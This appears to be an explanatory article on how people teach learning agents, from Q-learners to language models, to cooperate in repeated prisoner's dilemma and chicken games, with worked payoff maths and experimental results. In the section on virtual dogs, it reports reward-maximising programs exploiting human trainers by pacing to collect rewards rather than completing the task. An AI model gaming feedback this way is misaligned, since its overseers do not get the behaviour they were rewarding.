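# How people get learning agents to cooperate in repeated social dilemmas

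## Repeated social dilemmas and agents that learn

In a social dilemma, each party does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse if they all act selfishly. Two fishing crews that share a bay face this problem. Since 1950, researchers have studied such situations as games in which two players choose, often repeatedly, whether to cooperate or defect. For most of that time both players were people, but in many recent experiments one is a computer program. Some of these programs, called learning agents, change their behaviour during play in response to their results. A person playing with a learning agent can try to teach it by accepting a lower payoff now to change what it does later. Whether this can work depends on the game, how long the two play together and how the program chooses its moves.

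### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points (the reward). If both defect, each gets 1 (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (the temptation) and the cooperator gets 0 (the sucker's payoff). A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only their own move.

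In chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and swerving counts as cooperation and driving on as defection. Mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, so each player does best to drive on if the other will swerve and to swerve if the other will drive on. There are two equilibria in which one player swerves and the other drives on, and each player prefers the one where the other swerves. *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond* (Mu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the payoffs below for hawk-dove, a mathematically equivalent game. The survey separates two reasons to defect: greed, when defecting on a cooperator beats mutual cooperation, and fear, when mutual defection beats being the lone cooperator. The prisoner's dilemma involves both reasons, while chicken involves only greed.

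| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma (person, machine) | Chicken (person, machine) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Person cooperates, machine defects | 0, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Person defects, machine cooperates | 5, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

### Why repetition matters

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game with the payoff structure of a prisoner's dilemma one hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Repetition changes the problem because each player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves.

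Suppose one player follows grim trigger, which means cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting for good. A partner who always cooperates collects 3 points a round. A partner who defects collects 5 once and, at best, 1 in every round after that. Which is better depends on the continuation probability δ, the chance after each round that the pair will play another. The cooperator's expected total is 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ... = 3/(1 − δ), and the defector's is at most 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when δ is 1/2 or more.

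A supergame is a series of rounds with the same partner, and an experiment may contain several. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had each participant play seven supergames with a continuation probability of 0.8, for an expected length of five rounds each. Their payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 differed from those above and put the threshold for grim trigger at 0.35. Theorists often treat δ as a discount factor instead of a continuation probability. A discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to a reward one round later. The two interpretations are equivalent for a risk-neutral player.

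This argument requires an uncertain ending, because neither player loses anything later by defecting in a round that both know is the last. Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, report that when Bereby-Meyer and Roth ran ten-round games with a known end, players learned to cooperate in the first few rounds and mostly to stop by the final ones. Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The evolution of cooperation*, assumed instead that players would meet again with some probability, and showed that cooperation based on reciprocity could then get started and survive among many other strategies.

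Repetition does not guarantee cooperation. Always defecting is an equilibrium for two players however long the repeated game lasts. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) assembled laboratory data on human pairs. Average cooperation ranged from about 8% to about 90%, depending on the reward for cooperating and the probability that the game continued for another round.

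### What kind of machine is on the other side

Experimenters use several kinds of program as partners, and a person can teach only some of them.

The clearest case is a program that updates while the person plays. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, had more than 600 people play a 40-round market game against computers that followed one of five learning rules. Each side chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. Both sides earn more if both hold back, but each is tempted to produce extra. The game shares this tension with the prisoner's dilemma, though it is not one itself. Participants knew that they faced a computer with a fixed algorithm, but not which algorithm it was or that it learned.

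Other programs finish learning before researchers measure their behaviour. Kasberger and colleagues studied Q-learning, a learning rule that keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each situation. They trained pairs of Q-learning programs against each other until neither had changed its policy for 100 million rounds, or until a billion rounds had passed. Then they switched off the updating and recorded 1,000 more rounds. The people in their comparison played only other people, but a person playing one of these programs during the recorded rounds could not have changed its policy. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course unit *Cooperative Agents* also distinguishes static agents from agents that keep learning in deployment.

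A fixed-rule agent never learns, though its rule may react to the partner. The usual example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. When the partner cooperates, it cooperates in the next round, which can look like successful teaching. But the program stores only the last move, so after fifty rounds of cooperation it still responds to a single defection by defecting, as it would have in round two.

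Language models are harder to classify as learning or fixed-rule agents. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, 234 people took part, most of them paired with GPT-5.2. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, stayed the same throughout, but its prompt changed to include the moves so far and any chat with the participant. The researchers reset the model at the start of every supergame, so nothing carried over. Its play fitted tit-for-tat better than any other strategy they tested, which suggests that in practice participants faced something close to a fixed-rule agent. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a similar arrangement without people, in which models with fixed parameters play copies of themselves and draft and revise a written plan every few rounds.

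An agent with fixed weights can still learn during a game. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, networks that choose each move from the full record of the game so far, to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against randomly drawn fixed-rule agents. The trained model could identify a new partner's rule within one 100-round game and shift to the best reply, with no change to its weights. They then froze that model and trained a second program against it, which learned to push the frozen model into cooperating while taking the larger share for itself. The result shows that a partner with frozen weights can still be taught for as long as its record of the game lasts, but because every player was a program, it does not show that people could do the same.

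### How a learning rule picks the next move

Four of the rules that Dürsch and colleagues programmed recur throughout this literature. They behave very differently from one another when a person tries to influence them, and the two games above are enough to explain why.

A best-response program picks the move that would give it the highest payoff if its partner repeated their last move. In chicken, it swerves if the partner just drove straight and drives straight if the partner just swerved. In the prisoner's dilemma, it always defects because defection has the higher payoff against either move, so no sequence of moves by a person can get it to cooperate.

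A fictitious-play program counts how often its partner has made each move in all past rounds, treats those proportions as the odds for the next round, and picks the move with the highest expected payoff. Erev and Roth describe it as choosing the action with the best average outcome so far, which is equivalent if the program also counts what the other action would have earned. With the chicken payoffs above, it swerves once the partner has defected in more than half of all rounds. A person who has cooperated for ten rounds must therefore defect for eleven before the program swerves, whereas a best-response program swerves after one defection. In the market experiment, people likewise gained an edge over the best-response computers almost at once, but over the fictitious-play computers only gradually. In the prisoner's dilemma, fictitious play also always defects.

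Under imitation, specifically "imitate the best", the program compares its last payoff with its partner's and copies the move that earned more. In both games the defector earns more whenever the two moves differ. An imitator that has cooperated with a defector therefore switches to defection, and one that has defected returns to cooperation only through random noise. Dürsch and colleagues found that imitation was the only rule in their set that people could not exploit, though both sides earned very little in those games.

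A reinforcement learning program can work without the payoff table or a prediction of what its partner will do. It favors moves that have earned it more points. In the simple version that Roth and Erev introduced, the program keeps a running total of the points each move has earned and chooses moves with probability proportional to those totals. If both totals start at 10 and the program cooperates and gets 3, its chance of cooperating next time rises from 50% to 13 in 23, or about 57%. If it instead defects on a cooperator and gets 5, that chance falls to 10 in 25, or 40%. A person can therefore influence the program only through the payoffs that the person's own moves produce, and chance plays a large part. The highest individual scores in the market experiment came against this rule, but luck accounted for much of them. Q-learning is a related method that also keeps separate estimates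 for separate situations and counts expected future rewards.

### Strategic teaching

Strategic teaching means giving up payoff now to change what a learning partner will do later. The idea comes from research on people. In *Strategic Learning and Teaching*, Camerer and Ho (2000) discussed how managers might act to reassure partners or intimidate competitors.

An old experiment by Rapoport and Chammah, which Erev and Roth revisit, suggests that people do teach or reciprocate. Pairs of people played 300 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without knowing how many rounds there would be. Each player earned 1 for mutual cooperation and lost 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector won 10 and the other player lost 10. Cooperation rose from about 30% in the second block of 50 rounds to over 50% in the last block. Simple learning models without teaching or reciprocation predict that cooperation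 will fade, because players in these models only track which move has earned more, and defection earns more whatever the other player does.

Danieli later ran the experiment again in two versions. With fixed pairs, cooperation in the last 50 rounds reached 65%. When players switched partners at random within groups of four after every round, it dropped to 15%. The game and the number of rounds were the same, so the difference must come from having one partner whose later behaviour depends on one's own. This is good evidence against the simple models as accounts of fixed pairs, but weaker evidence for teaching, because a person who merely returns the treatment they get, with no plan to change anybody, could produce the same rise. No machine took part, and both players in a pair could influence each other. *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and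 Chong, 2000) found that a formal model that allowed for sophisticated players who teach described and predicted behaviour better than a purely adaptive one.

There is also a theoretical argument for teaching a learning opponent. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, considered learning rules that ignore the other player's payoffs and still reach equilibrium in every game that has one in pure (non-random) moves. He proved that a player who faces such a rule does better by teaching it than by adopting it too. Averaged over all games, the teacher can secure at least the payoff of a Stackelberg leader, a player who commits to a move first and lets the other adjust. In chicken, the leader benefits greatly by driving on and getting 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, the leader gains nothing extra, because the follower's best reply to either move is to defect, which leaves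 the leader with 1 at most.

Teaching a learning agent does not always benefit the agent. In the market game of Dürsch and colleagues, two firms in equilibrium earn 1,296 each. A leader who floods the market earns 1,458 and leaves the follower 729. Each firm would also earn 1,458 if both limited their output, so a successful leader gained no more than a cooperator would have. But a best-response program would not have kept its output low if the other firm did the same, and most people who tried to manipulate their computer taught it to produce less while they produced more. Very few tried to get it to cooperate.

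### Forcing, trusting and signalling

The ways of teaching a machine to cooperate can be sorted into three working categories, which a person is free to combine.

Forcing means reducing what the partner earns by not cooperating, or holding to one move until the partner adapts to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the machine defects on a cooperating person in round one and earns 5. The person then defects in round two, and the machine's second defection earns only 1. In chicken, if both defect in round one, they get nothing. The person defects again and a best-response machine swerves, so the person gets 4 and the machine gets 1. In machine learning, choosing moves with the partner's learning rule in mind is called opponent shaping. The Cooperative AI Foundation explains it with two friends who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If one of them only ever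 picks Stravinsky, a learning partner never gets a reward for picking Bach.

Trusting means cooperating before the partner has done so, or after it has defected, in the hope that it will follow. For example, the person cooperates in round one, the machine defects, and the person cooperates again in round two. If the machine then cooperates, both get 3 in that round. If it defects again, the person gets 0 over the two rounds, where defecting twice would have earned 2. Trust also risks reinforcing defection in a machine that learns by reinforcement, because defecting against a cooperator earns it 5, more than cooperating ever can, and it can keep earning 5 each round if the person cooperates unconditionally.

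Signalling means using messages or recognisable patterns of moves to show the partner what one intends or wants. For example, a person writes before round one, "I'll cooperate now and then copy whatever you do." The person cooperates but the machine defects, so the person defects in round two, as announced. A language model can take in such a message, but the simple learning rules above register only moves and payoffs, so a person can signal to them only through moves. In the concert game, a person might choose Stravinsky in round one and Bach in round two to propose taking turns, though a program that looks back only one round cannot detect the pattern.

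A person who plays tit-for-tat uses trust in the first round and force after any defection, and the regularity of their play may also serve as a signal. This makes the categories hard to apply to experimental data. A person who defects in round two may be punishing the machine or may have given up on it, and the recorded moves are the same either way.

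## How a partner's moves change what a learning agent does

Whatever a person means by defecting, the effect on a Q-learning program depends on how the resulting payoffs pass through the program's update rule.

### The Q-learning update

The program keeps a table of values, written Q(s, a), with one entry for each action a in each state s. The state is whatever the program can take into account when it chooses, usually the outcome of the previous round. After every round the program changes one entry:

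Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here a is the move the program has just made in state s, and r is the payoff it received. The new state is s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in the table for any action a′ in that state. The discount factor δ sets how much this estimate of future payoffs counts. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the new evidence. Suppose an entry is 10, the program earns 3, the best entry in the new state is 12, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.9. The new value is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (3 + 10.8), or 10.57.

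The other entries stay the same, so the program learns nothing in that round about the move it did not make. If it always chose the move with the highest value, it might never find out that another move was better. Most versions therefore explore by choosing a move at random with a small probability ε.

### A learner with no memory

The simplest learner has one value for cooperating, one for defecting and no memory of past moves. We assume for now that its discount factor is 0, so each value moves toward the average payoff from that move. A higher discount factor adds the same amount to both values in the long run, so their order doesn't change. The payoffs are the standard prisoner's dilemma values of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

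If the person always cooperates, the learner gets a reward of 3 when it cooperates and 5 when it defects. Its value estimates for the two moves approach 3 and 5, so it learns to defect. If the person always defects, the estimates approach 0 and 1, and it again learns to defect. In both cases the person's behaviour does not depend on the learner's, and defection earns a higher reward against a fixed move.

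When a person plays tit-for-tat, the learner's move in one round determines the person's move in the next. A learner with no memory of earlier rounds cannot represent this. It credits each payoff to the move it made in that round, although the payoff also depended on its move the round before. What it learns therefore depends on the order of its moves.

Suppose the learner repeats its moves in long runs. After the first round of each run, it earns 3 a round for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Its estimated values for the two moves approach 3 and 1, and it learns to cooperate. Now suppose it switches moves every round. Every cooperation follows a defection and earns 0, while every defection follows a cooperation and earns 5. So it learns to defect, even though the person follows the same rule in both cases.

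| What the person does | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Learner's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 5 | Defect |
| Always defects | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat, learner moves in long runs | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Tit-for-tat, learner chooses at random | 1.5 | 3 | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat, learner switches every round | 0 | 5 | Defect |

If the learner repeats its last move with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 5 − 4p. Cooperation looks better only when p is above 5/7, which means runs of the same move average more than 3.5 rounds. If the learner starts by choosing at random, its runs average two rounds, so it will prefer defection at first.

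Without exploration, the learner doesn't correct this mistake later, even though steady defection against tit-for-tat earns only 1. As it keeps defecting, the value of defection sinks until it falls just below the value of cooperation, and the learner tries cooperating. But the person is still copying the last defection, so cooperating earns 0 and its value drops below that of defection again. Whatever the learning rate, the learner goes back to defecting after one round, and it earns 5 because the person now copies its cooperation. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a value for cooperation of 1.5, four such attempts bring that value below 1, and the learner never tries cooperating again.

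Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, calls this situation a Q-trap and shows that it also arises with a more forgiving partner. The learner updated throughout, while its partner followed a fixed rule: it switched to defection after 5% of the learner's defections and 1% of the learner's cooperations, and returned to cooperation after 5% of the learner's cooperations. In one version, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.5, a learner that always cooperated would have earned 1.75 a round. Starting from defection, the Q-learner averaged between 1.07 and 1.26 under all twelve combinations of learning rate and exploration that Compte reports. Faster learning and more exploration helped it escape the trap but also made it fall back in sooner.

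### A learner that remembers the last round

If the learner has four states, one for each possible outcome of the previous round, then against tit-for-tat it can keep separate values for moves that follow its own cooperation and moves that follow its own defection. The discount factor now matters, because a defection lowers the learner's payoff one round later.

A learner that cooperated in the last round earns 3 now and 3 in the next round if it keeps cooperating. If it defects once and then returns to cooperating, it earns 5 now and 0 in the next round, because the person copies the defection. From the third round on, both plans earn 3 a round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3.

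Grim trigger needed a discount factor of only 1/2 with the same payoffs. Tit-for-tat requires a more patient learner because it forgives after one round, so the learner loses little by defecting occasionally. A learner with a discount factor between 1/4 and 2/3 does best against tit-for-tat by alternating between defection and cooperation, earning 5 in one round and 0 in the next. It would cooperate half the time, and playing tit-for-tat for more rounds would not change that, though longer punishments might. Even a patient learner, with a discount factor of 0.9, has to distinguish between two values that differ by about 2%, since cooperating forever is worth 30 and defecting once is worth 29.3.

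Simulated learners with memory can adapt to a partner that follows a fixed rule. *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) tested Q-learners that differed in how much history they received, how they stored it and how they explored. All of them learned to play optimally against a fixed tit-for-tat program, but they had more trouble with another learner, whose behaviour kept changing as it adapted. *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) reports a similar result for other fixed rules. In four simulated games, a program with a conditional rule chosen in advance played against a learner that could see the last outcome, and play settled into the result the rule was designed to produce.

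A consistent partner can influence a learner that also has other partners. *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (2024) reports simulations of a population that mixed Q-learners with tit-for-tat players. Q-learners with no tit-for-tat neighbour preferred defection in every state. Those with one such neighbour out of four began to cooperate, and those with two or more preferred cooperation in every state. No people took part in any of these studies, and the fixed-rule programs kept the same rules whatever the learners did.

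### Learning rate and exploration

The learning rate largely determines how many rounds it takes to teach an agent. If a move keeps earning the same payoff, its entry in the agent's table closes 90% of the gap to the right value in 15 updates at a learning rate of 0.15, but needs 230 at a rate of 0.01. An agent with one round of memory has eight entries and updates one per round. In a game of 40 rounds, the length that Dürsch and colleagues used with people, each entry would get five updates on average, which closes 56% of the gap at the faster rate and 5% at the slower one. A person could use a good teaching strategy against the slower learner and see no change before the game ended.

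A high learning rate makes learned cooperation easier to undo. Suppose the memoryless learner has settled on cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner, and its values are 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. It now defects once as an experiment and earns 5, which raises the value of defecting to 1 + 4α. When it cooperates in the next round, the partner retaliates, and the value of cooperating falls to 3 − 3α. If the learning rate α is below 2/7, or about 0.29, cooperating still has the higher value and the learner recovers. Above that rate, a single experiment puts it in the trap.

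Exploration has a similar drawback. Compte also simulated pairs of memoryless Q-learners that began in mutual defection and adapted to each other for 10,000 rounds. With a learning rate of 0.1, no pair escaped defection at any exploration rate from 2.5% to 20%. With a learning rate of 0.5 and 10% exploration, 92% of pairs escaped at some point, but they soon returned to defection. Even under the best combination of learning and exploration rates, the two agents cooperated in only about 18% of rounds.

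### Q-learners and people in the same game

In most of the cases so far, the learner's partner followed a fixed rule. Kasberger and colleagues studied games without such a partner, in which Q-learners played only other Q-learners and people played only other people. The study therefore doesn't cover people teaching machines.

The researchers used twelve versions of the prisoner's dilemma, which differed in the reward for mutual cooperation (32, 40 or 48) and the discount factor (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95). In every version, a lone defector earned 50, a lone cooperator earned 12, and mutual defection earned each player 25. In the baseline setting, the programs remembered one round and had a learning rate of 0.15. Exploration began at 100% and faded slowly enough that a program would try each entry about 20 times by chance alone. A second setting raised that number to 1,000. The researchers ran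 1,000 pairs of programs for each version and setting. For comparison with people, they recruited 240 participants for four of the versions and used data from earlier experiments for the other eight.

| Discount factor | Reward | People | Q-learners, baseline | Q-learners, more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 60% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 48 | 89% | 66% | 81% |
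| 0.95 | 32 | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 83% | 55% | 85% |
| 0.95 | 48 | 88% | 60% | 91% |

At the baseline setting, people cooperated more than the programs in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. More exploration made the programs more cooperative in versions where cooperation was already attractive and less cooperative in the others, so no setting made them more cooperative than people in every version.

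With the payoffs in the second row of the table, a learner facing tit-for-tat does better by cooperating than by defecting once its discount factor reaches 0.4, by the same reasoning that gave 2/3 above. The programs had a discount factor of 0.75 but still hardly ever cooperated. Cooperating would have been worthwhile with a partner who reciprocated, but neither program had such a partner while both were still experimenting. A person playing tit-for-tat might get much more cooperation out of the same learner, though Kasberger and colleagues did not test this.

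Q-learners and people cooperate at different levels but respond similarly to incentives. Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared simulated pairs of Q-learners with data on human pairs from many laboratory experiments. The correlation between their cooperation rates was consistently above 0.8. Games in which cooperation is risky for people, particularly because a lone cooperator gets a very low payoff, seem to make cooperation hard for Q-learners too.

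People and programs differed more in their strategies than in their cooperation rates. Where cooperation was attractive, with a reward of at least 40 and a discount factor of at least 0.9, variants of tit-for-tat and grim trigger accounted for 83% to 95% of human play. The programs sometimes learned tit-for-tat too, but they relied more on two strategies that Kasberger and colleagues did not find among people in these versions of the game. Win-stay-lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Win-shift-lose-shift cooperates only if both players defected in the last round, so two programs that follow it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. At the highest reward and discount factor, 64% of programs had learned win-shift-lose-shift, which explains why the programs' cooperation rate fell from 66% to 60% when the discount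 factor rose from 0.9 to 0.95.

These habits would matter to a person who played such a program after training had fixed its rule. If the person always cooperated, a win-shift-lose-shift program would defect in every round after the first, since the two would never both defect. A person playing tit-for-tat with a win-stay-lose-shift program would do well until one of them defected by mistake. The pair would then enter a three-round cycle in which they never both cooperate. To get out, the person would have to defect in the same round as the program and then cooperate in the next.

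A program's training partners also affect what it learns. When the researchers shuffled programs among partners in groups of ten, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Cooperation stayed below 10% except at the highest discount factor with a reward of 40 or more.

The learning rate mattered mostly when it was low. In the more favourable versions of the game, about 70% of programs learned to always defect at a rate of 0.05, compared with about 20% at higher rates, probably because exploration faded before the slow learners' values had changed enough. *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) proved that when learners from a wide class of similar programs play each other, they always end up in one of two states. The learning rate and the payoffs together determine whether they learn to cooperate or defect.

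### Chance and cooperation

Two learners given the same game and the same settings can end up behaving differently, because each one's early payoffs depend partly on luck. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, found that this luck helps learners cooperate. They studied pairs of programs that learned by playing each other and remembered only the previous round. The programs used Expected SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but averages over the values of a program's possible next moves instead of using the value of the best one. In one version of the game, mutual cooperation earned each program 1, mutual defection 0, a lone defector 1.5 and a lone cooperator −0.2.

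When exploration is rare, three strategies are stable if both programs use them: always defect, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift. Only win-stay-lose-shift reliably restores cooperation after a stray defection. In simulations, the programs started from 250 random tables and updated every value with its exact average, which removed chance from the learning process. At most 40% to 50% of these starting points led to win-stay-lose-shift, and only when the learning rate and the exploration rate were both below about 0.1.

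Finally, Barfuss and Meylahn let the programs learn from samples of actual play, a few thousand rounds at a time. The share of pairs that reached win-stay-lose-shift rose to over 80%. The shares of the other two strategies rose and then fell. They think this suggests that random fluctuations dislodge learners from defection more easily than from robust cooperation. Cooperation was still low when the programs explored too often, such as in 30% of rounds.

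The simulations are good evidence that chance helped these particular learners, but it is more doubtful that this result is relevant to a person teaching a machine. Learning from samples took on the order of 100,000 rounds, and updating after every round took about a million, far more than anybody will play. The result also depends on the payoffs. With the standard payoffs, a player who defects on a win-stay-lose-shift partner earns 5 and then 1, while a player who keeps cooperating earns 3 and 3. The totals are equal, but the defector gets more in the first round, so defecting is better with any discount factor below 1 and win-stay-lose-shift is not stable.

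Learning agents can also start cooperating without anyone deliberately rewarding or punishing them. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) simulated pairs of Q-learners that had no memory of past play and so could not retaliate. The pairs still cooperated, in cycles, over a wide range of payoffs. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), a program that stored its values in a small neural network went from always defecting to win-stay-lose-shift while playing against itself. An experimenter therefore needs a comparison, such as the same agent playing a partner who ignores its moves, before crediting a person's strategy for the agent's shift to cooperation.

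### What makes a learner teachable

A person can teach a learner to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma only if the learner judges its moves by what followed them. Fictitious play doesn't do this, and it always defects in this game. A memoryless Q-learner doesn't do it either if it also updates the move it did not make, using the payoff it would have received. Defection then looks better whatever the partner does. According to earlier work that Kasberger and colleagues cite, Q-learners that update both moves cooperate less than those that update only the move they made. A program that knows more about the payoff table can therefore be harder to teach.

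The learner also needs to connect the person's response with its own earlier move. One round of memory is enough against tit-for-tat if the discount factor is at least 2/3. Without memory, learning to cooperate depends on the learner happening to cooperate several times in a row. The person doesn't control the memory or the discount factor, and can't make up for a learner that stops exploring before it has tried cooperation or one that learns too slowly for the length of the game.

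The person's knowledge of the learner also matters. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) studied no-regret learners, which over time do about as well as if they had always played the best single move in hindsight. They asked whether a partner who does not know such a learner's payoffs can steer it to the outcome that a Stackelberg leader would choose. They proved that this is impossible if the partner knows only that the learner is no-regret. For two narrower types of algorithm, the partner could infer the payoffs from the learner's behaviour and then steer it. Even with full knowledge, the best strategy may not be easy to find. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) cites a proof that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can compute a near-optimal strategy against some standard no-regret learners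 in general games. These results concern a partner trying to maximise its own payoff. A person who only wants mutual cooperation in a two-move game with known payoffs has an easier problem.

A learner that responds to teaching can also be exploited. Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, paired a memoryless Q-learner with a program that had the learner's update rule and could track its values exactly. Two ordinary Q-learners cooperated about 95% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. The informed program lowered this to 60% by getting the learner to cooperate while the program defected, and roughly doubled its own discounted payoff. In a three-player game where everyone's interests coincided, the same kind of program raised the average payoff of all three players from 0.16 to 0.24. Ordinary Q-learners can be influenced in both ways because they treat the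 partner as a fixed part of their surroundings, unlike learners that anticipate how the partner will adapt.

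## How people teach when they know the machine is learning

A person who knows a learner's update rule can work out roughly what each response will teach it. Most people don't know the rule, so they rely on assumptions about how the machine learns, and they also have to decide what they want it to learn. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied both these assumptions and people's teaching goals, but none of the experiments described here used a repeated social dilemma, and in some of them the learner only appeared to learn.

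### Rewards as incentives and rewards as messages

Suppose a dog gets a biscuit for walking toward the house. Its owner may expect the dog to want more biscuits and do whatever brings them, or to understand the biscuit as a sign that going that way was correct. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) call these hypotheses reinforcement and communication, and match each with the kind of learner that such teaching would suit.

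A reward-maximising learner values an action by all the feedback it can expect from then on:

Q(s, a) = f₀ + δf₁ + δ²f₂ + ...

Here f₀ is the teacher's feedback on action a in state s, f₁ and f₂ are the feedback on the next two actions if the learner continues as profitably as it can, and δ is the discount factor. Q-learning is one way to estimate these values.

An action-signalling learner doesn't add up rewards. It keeps a probability for each plan that the teacher might have in mind and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

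P(plan | feedback) ∝ P(plan) × P(f₀ | s₀, a₀, plan) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, plan) × ...

Each factor after the first is the chance that a teacher with that plan would have given that feedback. Suppose the learner considers two plans equally likely, one along a path and one through a garden, and assumes that teachers reward 90% of correct steps and 10% of wrong ones. One reward for a step along the path raises the probability of the path plan from 50% to 90%, and a second raises it to about 99%.

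The same feedback works for both a reward-maximiser and an action-signalling learner when the lesson is a single action, such as pressing a lever, but it may not when the lesson has several steps. Suppose the owner gives the dog 1 point for every step toward the house, including the last, and nothing for a step back. One tile from the house, the dog can go in, which earns 1 and ends the lesson, or it can keep stepping back for nothing and forward for 1, which is worth δ + δ³ + δ⁵ + ... = δ/(1 − δ²). With a discount factor of 0.9, pacing is worth about 4.7, so a reward-maximiser never goes in. An action-signalling learner would learn the whole route from the same rewards.

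Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive reward cycle. The owner can break it by rewarding only the last step or by punishing steps back. In this example, a punishment of more than 0.71 for each step back is enough. The cycle also disappears if the dog cares little about the future, because pacing is worth more to it than going in only when δ is above about 0.62.

A person can create a similar cycle in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the person, hoping to encourage the machine, overlooks single defections and keeps cooperating as long as it returns to cooperation. A machine that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 and 3 in turn, an average of 4 per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

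### How people trained virtual dogs and children

To test which hypothesis fits people's teaching, Ho and colleagues put a virtual dog on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog had to walk from one corner to a house in the opposite corner, staying on a path along two edges and out of a garden that covered the other four tiles. After each move, participants chose feedback ranging from a mild electric shock to treats, which cost them nothing.

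In the first experiment, participants judged 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, and no program learned from their feedback. Of the 39 people in the analysis, 36 gave feedback containing at least one positive reward cycle, even by their own judgment of which combinations of reward and punishment a dog would like. One six-step loop led along the path, into the garden and back to the start, and their feedback for it added up to +1.20 on average, on a scale where the strongest reward counted as 1. The result did not depend on the type of feedback. In a second version, 36 of 40 people produced cycles when the options were physical, such as shocks and biscuits, and 35 of 40 did when the options were only scolding and praise.

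Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house, which neither hypothesis predicted. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the rest of the task.

Two further experiments, with 37 and 41 people in the analysis, used a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule regardless of the feedback. Participants in the first generally believed that the dog was responding to them. People judged the dog's ability accurately and gradually reduced their rewards as it improved, which weakens reward cycles. In the longer experiment, after the dog had performed perfectly for seven days, the total reward for the six-step loop was no longer clearly positive, but people still gave an average reward of about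 0.4 for correct steps on the way to the house.

The last three experiments, with 180 people each, used six programs that did learn from the feedback during the session. Four were reward-maximisers, two using a form of Q-learning and two planning ahead with a map of the grid. The other two were action-signalling learners. People taught all six to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling learners reliably learned to go into the house. The reward-maximisers tended to stay outside and collect rewards on the path.

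People could have taught the programs the whole task. In simulations, a teacher that gave a large reward only for entering the house and punished wrong turns trained all six programs. But participants did not lower their rewards for the programs that exploited them. In one experiment, they gave larger rewards to the planning programs than to the Q-learners, although the planners were better at exploiting people and harder to train. The results were similar when the pupil was a four-year-old boy named Alex instead of a dog.

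This is strong evidence that people do not naturally design feedback for a reward-maximiser and are slow to notice when they are dealing with one. It is weaker evidence about what people assume of machines, because although participants knew the pupils were virtual, Ho and colleagues presented them as dogs or a child, never as AI. People may expect a child to understand praise in a way they would not expect a program to.

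### Short-sighted learners are easier to train

The programs that frustrated people in these experiments could look several steps ahead. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, tested whether the discount factor itself makes a learner hard to teach. They analysed 915 training sessions by 305 people, each of whom trained three virtual dogs that learned during the session. Four groups trained Q-learners with discount factors of 0, 0.1, 0.45 or 0.9, and a fifth group trained an action-signalling learner.

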